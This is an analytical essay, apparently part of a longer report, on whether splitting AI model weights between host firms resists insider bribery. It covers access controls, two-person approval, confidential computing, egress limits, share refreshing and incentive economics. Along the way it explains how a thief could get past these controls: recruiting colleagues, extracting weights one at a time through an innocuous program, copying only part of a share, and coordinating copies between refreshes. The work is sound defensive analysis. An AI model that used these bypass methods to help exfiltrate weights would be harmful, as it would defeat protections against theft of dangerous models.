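Reporting a bribe offer doesn't always stop the buyer, though. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov, but the court documents identify the other suspected members of his group only by nicknames. A buyer who stays abroad could send someone else.

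## How far can limits on employee access close the gap?

An engineer who can copy firm A's share without help can also sell it without help. The firm can make this harder by designing its systems so that several people must cooperate to copy the share out. In the running example, one person at each firm is enough.

Bribing a few more people adds little to the buyer's costs but does more to raise the chance that someone reports the plan.

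### The chance that nobody reports

Suppose that each person the buyer approaches reports the offer with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. If the buyer needs one person at each of two firms, the chance that neither reports is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the buyer needs three people at each firm, the chance that none of the six reports is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%.

| People needed at each of two firms | 10% report | 30% report | 50% report |
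|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 53% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

This calculation assumes that the buyer approaches only the people the plan needs and never has to replace anyone who refuses. In practice, some people will refuse without reporting the offer, and the buyer will have to approach others, who may report it. If 10% of those approached would accept and 30% would report, the buyer has a one in four chance of filling each place before someone reports. The plan then succeeds 6% of the time if it needs one person per firm, and about once in 4,000 attempts if it needs three.

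The 30% is an assumption. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was later convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Fewer than that will have told anyone. But someone offered a bribe knows what is going on, unlike colleagues who saw only odd behaviour.

### When the people know each other

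Multiplying the probabilities is right only if people decide independently, but a buyer can recruit one insider at each firm and let him approach his colleagues. The insider knows which of them are short of money or angry with management, and can sound them out slowly. The dishonest ransom negotiator, for example, had an accomplice at his own company. If the first person at each firm reports with probability 0.3 but the two friends he picks report with probability 0.05 each, the plan goes unreported 40% of the time, compared with 12% if all six people report with probability 0.3.

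Loyalty can also vary from team to team. Suppose half of all teams never report anything, and each member of the other teams reports with probability 0.6. The average chance that a person reports is still 30%, and a plan that needs one person at each of the two firms still goes unreported 49% of the time. If it needs three people from one team at each firm, it goes unreported 28% of the time. Requiring more people from the same team can't bring this below 25%, because a quarter of the time the teams at both firms are ones that never report. An approver from another department would help more than a fourth person from the same team.

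Some employees may not realise they have anything to report. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and can disguise a bribe as payment for trying out a new product. An approver may believe a colleague who claims to need access for a repair, in which case the buyer doesn't have to bribe the approver. Threats also discourage reporting, and RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives. Some states train agents before they apply for the job, so these agents receive no bribe offer that they could report.

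### Approval by two people

The most common way to raise the number of employees an attacker needs is to require a second person's approval. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic does this for its own model weights. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to authorise the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Bribing one employee or stealing one account is therefore not enough to get the weights.

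The rule has to cover every way of reaching the share, because a thief will choose the one that takes the fewest people. An engineer who can't open the file may be able to change the program that opens it, so RAND also asks for two approvals on sensitive code, with no way to force a change through. RAND also warns that someone can extract the whole model by repeatedly running a program that reads out a single weight by its position, even though such a program seems safe to approve.

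The risk also depends on how many people can take part. Suppose that 1% of staff would sell, again independently. If 20 people at a firm can each copy the share alone, the chance that at least one would sell is 18%. If copying takes two of the 20, the chance that at least two would sell is 1.7%. The two-person rule therefore cuts the chance that both firms have enough willing sellers from 3.3% to 0.03%. But if any two of 100 people can copy the share, the chance at each firm is 26%, which is worse than letting 20 people act alone.

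### Hardware that hides the share from administrators

An administrator who controls a server can normally read whatever is in its memory, without asking anyone for approval. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running a program in a sealed part of the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains the method for a complete model, but it should work in the same way for a share:

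1. The developer encrypts the share before sending it to the host, and keeps the key.
2. The host starts the program that runs the model inside the sealed area, whose memory even the operating system can't read.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key of its own. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the decryption key only to the approved program.
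5. The program decrypts the share inside the sealed area and sends out only what the protocol requires.

If the disk and memory are encrypted, an administrator who copies either one gets scrambled data. The graphics chip needs the same protection because it does most of the computing. Nvidia's H100 supports this, and Chrapek and colleagues measured a modest slowdown.

The host still has to guarantee that the signing key hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures programs correctly. A small group of hardware specialists could therefore defeat the protection for everyone. RAND also warned in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics chips didn't yet protect against physical attacks, and the host's staff have physical access to the machines.

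Sealed hardware also gives the developer's staff a new way to leak the weights. If the developer alone decides which program may receive the key, a few of its engineers could approve a program that leaks the share and run it at every host, so splitting the weights would give no protection against them. Each host should therefore run only versions that its own staff have also reviewed and approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of dangerous models may want to keep the weights sealed from the start of training, so that even the developer can't read them. That would also protect the developer's complete copy, which a buyer could otherwise get from its staff.

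### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so a host can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves its secure machines. For its fourth security level, RAND suggests using hardware such as low-capacity cables to keep the total to around 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years.

A thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. If the file stores 16 bits per weight, a thief who could use both reductions would need only a sixteenth of it, which would take 15 months to copy. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file.

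This applies to additive shares as well, even though they look like noise. Suppose the dial has a million positions and the shares of the weight 37 are 582,082 and 417,955. They add up to 1,000,037, which is 37 on the dial. A thief who knows that every weight is below 100 needs only the last two digits of each share, 82 and 55. The tens digits alone, 8 and 5, add up to 13, or 3 after wrapping around, so the weight is roughly 30 to 50. The thief can likewise do without most of an 8-terabyte share.

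Running a split model, unlike an ordinary one, requires the hosts to send each other enormous amounts of data. Yan and colleagues tested Comet on a 5-gigabit connection, which could carry 8 terabytes in under four hours. A strict limit on the connection between hosts would stop the model from working. Inspecting the messages wouldn't help much, because both the messages and the shares look random. But in many of these protocols the amount of traffic depends only on the size of the model and the length of the text, so a host can calculate how much traffic to expect and investigate any excess. It can apply the strict limit to all its other connections.

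In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

### Shares that expire

If holders regularly replace their shares with fresh ones, a buyer can't combine shares collected months apart. "Proactive Secret Sharing" (Herzberg et al., 1995) shows how to do this without ever rebuilding the secret.

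In the 2-of-3 example, the weight 37 is the height of a line at position zero, and the firms hold the shares 57, 77 and 97 on a dial numbered 0 to 100. Each firm picks a random line that has height zero at position zero and sends the other two firms the heights of that line at their positions. Each firm then adds its own line's height at its position and the two heights it receives to its old share. If the slopes are 12, 7 and 11, they add up to 30, so the firms add 30, 60 and 90 and end up with 87, 36 and 86. These new shares lie on a new line that still has height 37 at position zero.

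The firms then erase their old shares. A thief who combines firm 1's old 57 with firm 2's new 36 gets 78, which is useless. The refresh works only if the firms also erase any backups of the old shares.

Refreshing the shares is very effective against unconnected leaks. If two shares leak at independent random times in a year, both leaks fall in the same week about once in 52 cases. A weekly refresh looks practical for two hosts with 8-terabyte shares, since it requires sending only about 8 terabytes of random numbers.

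A buyer can get around limits on employee access by coordinating an engineer at each firm. If the two engineers copy the same tenth of their shares in the same week, the buyer can rebuild that tenth of the weights and keep it for good. They can copy the next tenth a week later. The buyer needs both insiders active at the same time, and if either is caught halfway through, the buyer has only half the model.

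### Thresholds inside each firm

An ordinary threshold scheme requires a set number of shares, no matter who holds them. If three engineers at each of two firms hold one share each in a 4-of-6 scheme, the three at firm A need only one accomplice at firm B to reach the threshold. Gustavus Simmons's "How to (Really) Share a Secret" (1988) describes schemes that require enough people from each group, as when two countries must both consent to an action under a treaty.

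The two-firm example can work this way with a second layer of sharing. Firm A holds 82 and splits it among three engineers so that any two of them can rebuild it. Firm B does the same with its 55. Recovering the weight now takes two engineers at each firm. If each person independently has a 30% chance of reporting the plan, a plan that needs four people goes unreported 24% of the time.

A host can divide its share of the weights among several engineers, but it still has to use that share to run the model. If the engineers combine their pieces on an ordinary server, the server's administrator can copy the whole share. The host could instead keep the pieces apart while the model runs, but that would take more machines and even more messages between them, and running a large model split between two hosts is already impractically slow.

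Splitting only the key that decrypts the share would add much less overhead. Two engineers would enter their pieces of the key when the server starts, and the sealed hardware would combine them. The threshold protects the stored share, and the hardware protects it while the model is running.

### What RAND asks of staff

RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop. Its rules for staff become much stricter from the third level on, and each level includes the ones below it:

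| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of staff controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Regular security training and a log of every access to the weights |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 20 people able to copy the weights, two approvals for sensitive code, and screening every six months |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | No one or two people able to reach the machines without further approval, a wait of about 24 hours for code changes, and occasional integrity tests |
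| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system, and bodyguards or similar protection for staff at risk |

The third level also allows up to 50 people to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 to use them through a system that limits output. RAND wrote these rules for AI developers. If applied to host firms, they would set a maximum on the number of people a buyer could usefully approach.

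Monitoring and approval rules make an employee less useful to an attacker, whether the employee was bribed or threatened. But only the fifth level includes physical protection for staff, which makes threats less likely to work. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level. It also doubted that a standard cloud service could provide the isolation needed for the fourth, although a more specialised service might.

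Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### What developers and hosts promise

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections, including more than 100 new security controls, that Anthropic adopted as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, including code review by several people, access approval and measures against insider threats.

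However, the standard excluded the insiders who matter most here. Anthropic promised protection only against basic insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider, whatever their skill. An engineer at a host who can copy a share would fall into that group, if the definition covers other companies' employees at all.

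Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy that contains the standard. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and updated it three more times by the end of May. None of the log entries since version 2.2 mentions insiders, so the log doesn't show whether the exclusion survived the rewrite.

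Of the hosts' promises that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss, Amazon's is the most specific. Amazon designed Nitro, the system that runs its cloud servers, to prevent its own operators from reaching customers' data, and it includes this guarantee in its service terms. A third party has checked the design. Google and Microsoft also offer confidential computing, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the three companies' products provide only some of the guarantees a fully confidential system needs, and that outsiders have difficulty verifying limits on operators.

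If Amazon's operators really can't read a customer's memory, bribing an ordinary administrator probably wouldn't get a buyer Amazon's share of the weights. The buyer would need someone who can change the Nitro system itself or the program that the developer runs on it.

### Who maintains the controls, and what do they cost?

All of these measures depend on people who install, update and repair them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce. A bypass may be perfectly reasonable. In a 2-of-2 scheme, the model stops whenever either host is down, so a host might keep an emergency account that lets one engineer restart the system at night. Here is how an invented host could look after adopting most of the measures above:

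| Way to get the share | People who must cooperate |
|---|---|
| Request the file and get approval | 2 |
| Combine pieces of the decryption key | 2 |
| Change the program, with two reviewers | 3 |
| Use the emergency account | 1 |
| Restore an old unencrypted backup | 1 |

One person can still sell the share, so the firm has gained very little until it deals with the old backup and the emergency account. Refreshing the shares makes the old backup useless. The emergency account is harder to remove, because someone has to be able to fix the system when the usual approvers are unavailable.

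Employees of a host's suppliers could also help a thief. RAND describes how hackers in 2022 got into Okta, which manages employees' logins for other firms, through one of Okta's own suppliers, and from there reached 366 companies. If both hosts use the same login service, one person at that service might be able to act as an approved employee at both. A thief would then need only one accomplice, even if each host had three approvers. Using different suppliers would avoid this, but the hosts would have to tell each other, or the developer, which ones they use.

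The restrictions also slow work. Many popular programs for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so they don't meet RAND's requirements even at the third level. The restrictions needed to protect research ideas are more burdensome still, because a person can pass on an idea in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to such ideas and finds that protecting them against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

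A host firm has an easier task, because its staff only have to keep the model running and don't need to read the weights. The main drawback for the host is slower repairs. RAND's fifth security level bars technicians from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A host that promises customers constant service would find that hard to accept. It could instead keep the emergency account and set it to alert the developer and the other host immediately whenever someone uses it. The alert might come too late if an engineer could copy the host's share of the weights in minutes, but a strict limit on outgoing data would give the developer and the other host days or weeks to respond.

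## Can pay, penalties and rewards make refusal the better choice?

Besides limiting access, a host can try to make selling its share less attractive to its engineers. In the running example, each engineer would accept a bribe of 5 million dollars, or 10 million if engineers who are caught lose the bribe. Each bribe would have to rise to 2.5 billion dollars for the two together to cost as much as the weights are worth to the buyer. Employers can give engineers more to lose, states can punish them more harshly, and either can pay people who report an offer.

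### Pay that an engineer would lose

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government could stop its law enforcers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose money if dismissed. Suppose an inspector can take a bribe of 10,000 dollars and has a one in five chance of getting caught, which means losing both the bribe and the job. The bribe is worth 8,000 dollars on average. Dismissal happens only one time in five, so it has to cost the inspector 40,000 dollars to cancel that gain. In general, for a bribe b and a chance q of getting caught, the job must be worth b(1 − q)/q more than the next best one.

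The government can recover this cost by charging new inspectors an entrance fee of 40,000 dollars. It pays them interest on the fee each year as extra salary and returns the 40,000 as a pension if they stay honest until they retire. Honest inspectors earn no more over a career than they would elsewhere, but they always have 40,000 dollars at stake.

The engineer has a one-half chance of getting caught, so the job would have to be worth 2.5 billion dollars more than any other. No engineer could pay that as an entrance fee. Without the fee, the host would pay 5% interest on that sum, which is 125 million dollars a year for each engineer, or 2.5 billion if 20 people could copy the share.

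Even small deposits of this kind are rare. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, show that in a simple model a firm that could demand any deposit would spend nothing on monitoring. If a cheating worker had a 10% chance of being noticed even without monitoring, a deposit of ten times the gain from cheating would be enough to deter them. Real firms spend heavily on monitoring instead. Many workers lack the cash for a large deposit, but that doesn't explain why firms don't take at least a small one. A dishonest firm could also invent an offence to keep the money, and could threaten to do so even if the money would go to charity.

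Dickens and colleagues find two other reasons more plausible. Courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty larger than the damage, and harsh penalties can make honest employees feel distrusted. The legal obstacle may matter less for model weights, because if a sale cost the host 20 billion dollars, the damage would far exceed any deposit an engineer could afford. But if only one share leaked, the host might struggle to prove any damage.

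Unvested shares avoid most of these problems. Many technology companies pay engineers partly in company stock that they receive over several years, and those who leave early lose the rest. Employees don't have to hand over cash, and Dickens and colleagues note that courts don't usually treat dismissal as a penalty, even when the employee loses valuable seniority pay. A pension would be a weaker deposit in the United States, because courts read federal law as protecting private pensions from forfeiture even when the employee's crime broke a duty to the employer (Stein 2014).

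Suppose the engineer receives another 200,000 dollars of stock each year, and each grant vests in four equal yearly parts. The engineer then always has between 300,000 and 500,000 dollars of unvested stock, which raises the 10 million dollar price by 3 to 5%, and the buyer can add that to the bribe. An engineer who has resigned loses the unvested stock anyway, so it no longer deters a theft during the notice period.

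### Technicians and contractors

Many people who work near the servers earn much less than engineers and own no stock. The pay in this table is invented. Each person's loss is 25 years' pay, the same multiple as the engineer's 10 million dollars, plus any unvested stock:

| Person with access | Yearly pay | Loss if caught | Price if the bribe is kept | Price if a caught insider forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
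| Engineer with unvested stock | 400,000 | 10.5 million | 5.25 million | 10.5 million |
| Data-centre technician | 80,000 | 2 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Contractor | 40,000 | 1 million | 0.5 million | 1 million |

The gap may be smaller, because a contractor may fear prison as much as an engineer does. If fines and prison are equivalent to losing 4 million dollars for everyone, the contractor's price rises to 2.3 million or 4.6 million dollars.

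Paying a hundred technicians like engineers would cost 32 million dollars a year but raise the price of bribing one of them by only 4 to 8 million. It would be cheaper to prevent technicians from accessing the host's share of the weights. A host has even less leverage over contractors, because it has no stock to withhold from them and the agency that employs them may send them to another customer.

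### People who can't pay

If an engineer stole weights, the host could sue for its whole loss, but the engineer could pay only a tiny part of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies how people behave when they are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay the full amount a court might award. A person with 30,000 dollars treats a possible judgment of 100,000 dollars like one of 30,000.

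Suppose a precaution costs $500 and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident does $100,000 of damage, the precaution saves $1,000 on average and is worth taking. But a person with only $30,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves them only $300 on average and they do better to skip it. In Shavell's model, people with few enough assets take no care at all if they are liable for every accident they cause.

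An engineer with 3 million dollars would be deterred no more by a lawsuit for 20 billion than by one for 3 million. Raising a penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught, but only if the offender can pay it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, therefore distinguish offenders who can't pay from those who aren't caught, which earlier writers had treated as one problem. An engineer who steals a share may well be unable to pay and also go uncaught.

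Shavell discusses several remedies:

- The law can make someone else liable, such as the employer. This helps if the employer has money and can control the employee's behaviour.
- It can require insurance. But if insurers can't see how careful their customers are, the insurance can make them less careful, and an insured thief would have even less to fear.
- It can require a minimum level of wealth. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. A host that let only millionaires run its servers would have trouble hiring.
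- It can threaten prison, which also works on people with no money, but is expensive for society. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) reach a similar view of offences that harm the environment, where prison can be the second-best choice if offenders can't pay or the law sets fines too low.

### When to punish employees as well as their firm

In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) asked whether the state should punish employees when their firm already pays for the harm they cause. The case for doing so is that the firm has limited power to punish them. It can dismiss them, withhold their pay and sue for what they own, but dismissal hurts little if another employer will hire them. The state can collect more than the firm, because people who would otherwise go to jail will borrow from friends and relatives to pay a fine.

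In their example, a careless employee has a 4% chance of causing an accident that does 500,000 dollars of damage. Taking care requires effort that the employee values at 2,000 dollars and cuts the chance to 1%, which saves the firm 15,000 dollars on average. The worst the firm can do after an accident is to withhold the year's wage of about 32,000 dollars. Taking care lowers the chance of that by three percentage points, which is worth less than 1,000 dollars to the employee, so the employee doesn't take care. If the state adds a fine of 100,000 dollars, taking care is worth about 4,000 dollars and the employee does it.

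The firm's total cost per employee falls from 50,000 to 38,000 dollars, even though it has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine. Polinsky and Shavell would also reduce the firm's own liability by the amount of the fine, so that the fine and the liability together equal the harm. That brings the cost down to 37,000 dollars.

Although Polinsky and Shavell study accidents and stealing a share of the weights is deliberate, the same gap between harm and punishment exists. They add that the punishment must be harsher when an employee might go unidentified among colleagues, as at a host where several engineers used the share on the day someone copied it.

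They also find that charging the firm more than the harm doesn't usually help, because the firm is already using its harshest punishments. A larger charge could lead it to pay better or monitor more, but could also backfire. Hamdani and Klement, who study criminal penalties for professional firms, argue that very harsh penalties can discourage a firm from looking for staff misconduct. Adding a huge contractual penalty for a leaked share therefore probably won't make the host's engineers much harder to bribe.

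### What US law threatens

The main American law on stealing trade secrets is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It covers two offences, and the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section and the one after it set these maximum penalties:

| Offence | Individual | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, where the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years in prison and a fine of 5 million dollars | 10 million dollars or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater |
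| Theft of trade secrets for anyone else's economic benefit | 10 years in prison and a fine | 5 million dollars or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater |

The espionage penalties had not changed by the end of June 2026. The Act doesn't state a fine for individuals who commit ordinary theft, but general federal rules limit it to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Fines for espionage can also reach twice the gain or loss.

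The organisational fines could deter a company from buying stolen weights. If the weights are worth 5 billion dollars to the company, the fine could reach 15 billion. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine could be 7.5 billion, more than the weights are worth. The fines can deter only buyers that American courts can reach, which excludes foreign intelligence services.

A fine of twice the gain deters the engineer less than it appears to, because the engineer can pay only the bribe and whatever else he or she owns. If the engineer owns another 3 million dollars, not already counted in the 10 million, the fine raises the bribe needed from 10 million to 13 million dollars. If the engineer could pay the full fine, no bribe would be large enough when the chance of getting caught is one half, because each extra dollar of bribe would bring an extra two-dollar fine half the time,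 which cancels the gain.

The threat of prison can deter people who have no money left to lose. The court cases suggested that a year of freedom is worth 0.55 to 1 million dollars, so a 15-year sentence is as bad as losing 8 to 15 million dollars. The engineer would also lose 6 million in pay, so the bribe would have to be 14 to 21 million dollars if a caught engineer forfeits it. Bribing two engineers would still cost less than 1% of what the weights are worth.

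Prosecutors might not be able to seek the maximum penalty. If the buyer hides any link to a foreign government, the engineer could face only the lesser charge, because espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit such a government. A defence lawyer might also argue that one share isn't a trade secret, since it reveals nothing by itself. But both sections of the Act also punish attempts and conspiracies, so a seller could still be convicted even if the second share never arrived.

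### A reward for reporting an offer

The central argument against trusting the firms is that a bribe too small to interest a firm can be large for an engineer. Defenders of split weights can reply that if 20 million dollars is trivial to a firm that could lose 20 billion, the firm can easily offer that much to any employee who reports a bribe.

Let R be that reward. An engineer who refuses and reports now gains R, so accepting is the better choice only when the bribe is above

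qD + m + R

As before, this is divided by 1 − q if a caught engineer forfeits the bribe. A reward of 20 million dollars is 0.1% of one firm's loss. It raises the price per engineer from 5 to 25 million dollars, so the buyer has to pay 50 million for two. That is five times as much as before, but only 1% of what the weights are worth.

| Reward | Price if the bribe is kept | Price if a caught engineer forfeits it | Two engineers, as a share of the weights' value |
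|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 10 million | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| 20 million | 25 million | 50 million | 1 to 2% |
| 200 million | 205 million | 410 million | 8 to 16% |
| 1 billion | 1.005 billion | 2.01 billion | 40 to 80% |
| 2.5 billion | 2.505 billion | 5.01 billion | 100 to 200% |

The reply therefore fails against a buyer who would pay up to the full value of the weights. The firm can afford 20 million dollars because its loss is so large, but the buyer stands to gain enough to offer 25 million. To outbid the buyer, each firm would have to promise between 1.2 and 2.5 billion dollars.

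A firm that was sure to lose $20 billion otherwise would pay $2.5 billion to prevent it. But if a serious buyer has only a 20% chance of turning up, promising $2.5 billion would cost up to $500 million on average, several times what the firm would spend on monitoring on either of the earlier curves. A $20 million reward would cost at most $4 million on average.

That smaller reward would still exceed the bribes known from court cases, so it would outbid the kind of criminal group that offered a Tesla employee a million dollars or less. It can also persuade people to report offers they would otherwise have refused without telling anyone. If it raised the share who report from 45% to 80% in the earlier calculation, the buyer's chance of getting both shares would fall from about 3% to about 1%.

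The reward could also weaken the motives of people who would have reported anyway. Dickens and colleagues cite Richard Titmuss's 1971 work on blood donation, in which paying people seemed to undermine their wish to do the right thing. In the formula, a reward that lowers the moral cost m by more than R makes the engineer cheaper to bribe. A firm could reduce this risk by presenting the money as compensation for the trouble a report can cause.

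### Staged approaches and false reports

A large reward gives people a reason to fake an approach. Suppose the host pays only after a court has convicted the buyer. An engineer could ask a friend to pose as the buyer, plead guilty and share the reward. The Russian who approached the Tesla employee got 10 months. If a year of freedom is worth a million dollars, the same sentence would cost the friend about 0.8 million. If the fraud has a one-half chance of being discovered, and each of them would then lose 10 million dollars, staging the approach is profitable once the reward is above about 21 million.

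With a reward of 2.5 billion dollars, the engineer and the friend would gain more than a billion on average from fraud. Harsher penalties for fraud can't prevent this, because they are judgment-proof too. The reward needed to outbid a determined buyer is about a hundred times the reward that would make fraud worthwhile.

Paying without a conviction makes fraud easier, because the engineer could invent a buyer abroad and nobody would have to go to prison. On the same assumptions, a false report then becomes profitable once the reward is above 10 million dollars. But if the host insists on a conviction, people who report a real buyer abroad may never be paid, and those are the buyers most worth hearing about. A host could pay a modest sum for any credible report and the rest when investigators confirm it. The contracts by Dong and colleagues reward a cloud firm for exposing its partner and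 punish a firm that makes up a case.

The authorities could avoid having to choose R by letting anyone who reports an offer keep the money the buyer has already paid. An engineer who receives 100 million dollars in advance would keep all of it by reporting the offer but would risk prison by delivering the share. Reporting is then better at any price, and an engineer and a friend who stage an offer gain nothing, because they only get back the friend's own money. The buyer can defeat this design by paying only after delivery, if the engineer trusts the buyer enough to agree. The authorities would also have to give up money that they normally seize.

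A reward shouldn't go to someone who sells the share first and reports the buyer afterwards, since the buyer would already have a copy. An engineer who did the buyer a small favour and is now being blackmailed is a harder case, because he or she may not dare to come forward without a promise of leniency.

### Why people may keep quiet anyway

The formula with R assumes that the firm believes the report and pays, but employees may expect otherwise. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) offers a model of why warnings so often fail in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where public inquiries over three decades have found that hospitals ignored warnings and punished the people who gave them. The model is theoretical and concerns hospitals, so it can only suggest what might happen at a host firm.

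A person who reports pays a cost c in either case. If management accepts the report, he or she gains a benefit B. If management rejects it, he or she suffers a punishment P. Reporting beats silence only when the chance π that management accepts the report satisfies

π > (c + P) / (B + P)

Suppose a report that management believes earns a reward of 20 million dollars, c is zero, and an engineer whom management disbelieves loses 6 million in future pay. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of being believed is above 23%. At 30%, reporting is worth 1.8 million dollars on average, which raises the acceptance price from 5 to 6.8 million. If the engineer were certain to be believed, reporting would be worth the full 20 million and the price would rise to 25 million. The firm can therefore raise the price more by convincing staff that it will believe them than by doubling the reward.

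Whether management believes a report depends partly on colleagues. In Ercole's model, colleagues who support a report have to give evidence, which exposes their own conduct to investigators, so they may stay silent even if they believe it. Similarly, people at a host who routinely approve access requests without reading them could have reason not to back an engineer who reports a colleague's suspicious request. Ercole also finds that protecting whistleblowers from dismissal can increase the number of reports without making management accept more of them.

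Some colleagues may go further and collect complaints against the person who reported. In the NHS model, they do this to deflect scrutiny or please management. An accomplice in a theft would have a much stronger motive to do so.

In the model, management also has weak incentives to act on reports. Legal liability for rejecting a true report matters only in proportion to the chance that the mistake is discovered. At a host, that chance could be small, since nobody may ever notice a copied share. A host does have more to lose than a hospital. If an investigation costs a million dollars and a successful sale would cost the firm 10 billion on average, the firm should investigate any report with more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a sale. But the manager who receives the report doesn't bear that loss, and may not want to explain how the buyer found the team.

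Ercole suggests an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, adapted from the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of cartels. Under this proposal, hospitals would also have to publish the outcome of each report and promptly investigate suspected collusion against a whistleblower. For split weights, the developer could receive reports directly and pay the rewards, since it loses most if the weights leak and its staff have no reason to protect the host's managers. It could also promise that nobody will be punished for minor breaches of the access rules that come up during an investigation.

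### All the measures together

Suppose a developer and its hosts get pay, penalties and rewards right. An engineer who is caught would lose 6 million dollars in pay and half a million in stock. Counting a 15-year sentence as another 15 million, the total loss is 21.5 million, and the engineer forfeits the bribe. Both firms also offer a 20 million dollar reward, and staff trust them to pay it.

| Chance of getting caught | Price of one engineer | Two engineers, as a share of the weights' value |
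|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62 million | 2.5% |
| 90% | 394 million | 16% |
| 95% | 809 million | 32% |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 165% |

If the chance of getting caught is one half, the extra measures raise the bribe price from 10 million dollars to 60 million. With these measures, bribing both engineers would cost as much as the weights are worth if the chance of getting caught reached about 98.4%, compared with 99.6% without them. The firm could then miss 1.6% of thieves instead of 0.4%, but it would still have to catch almost every thief and recover the money.
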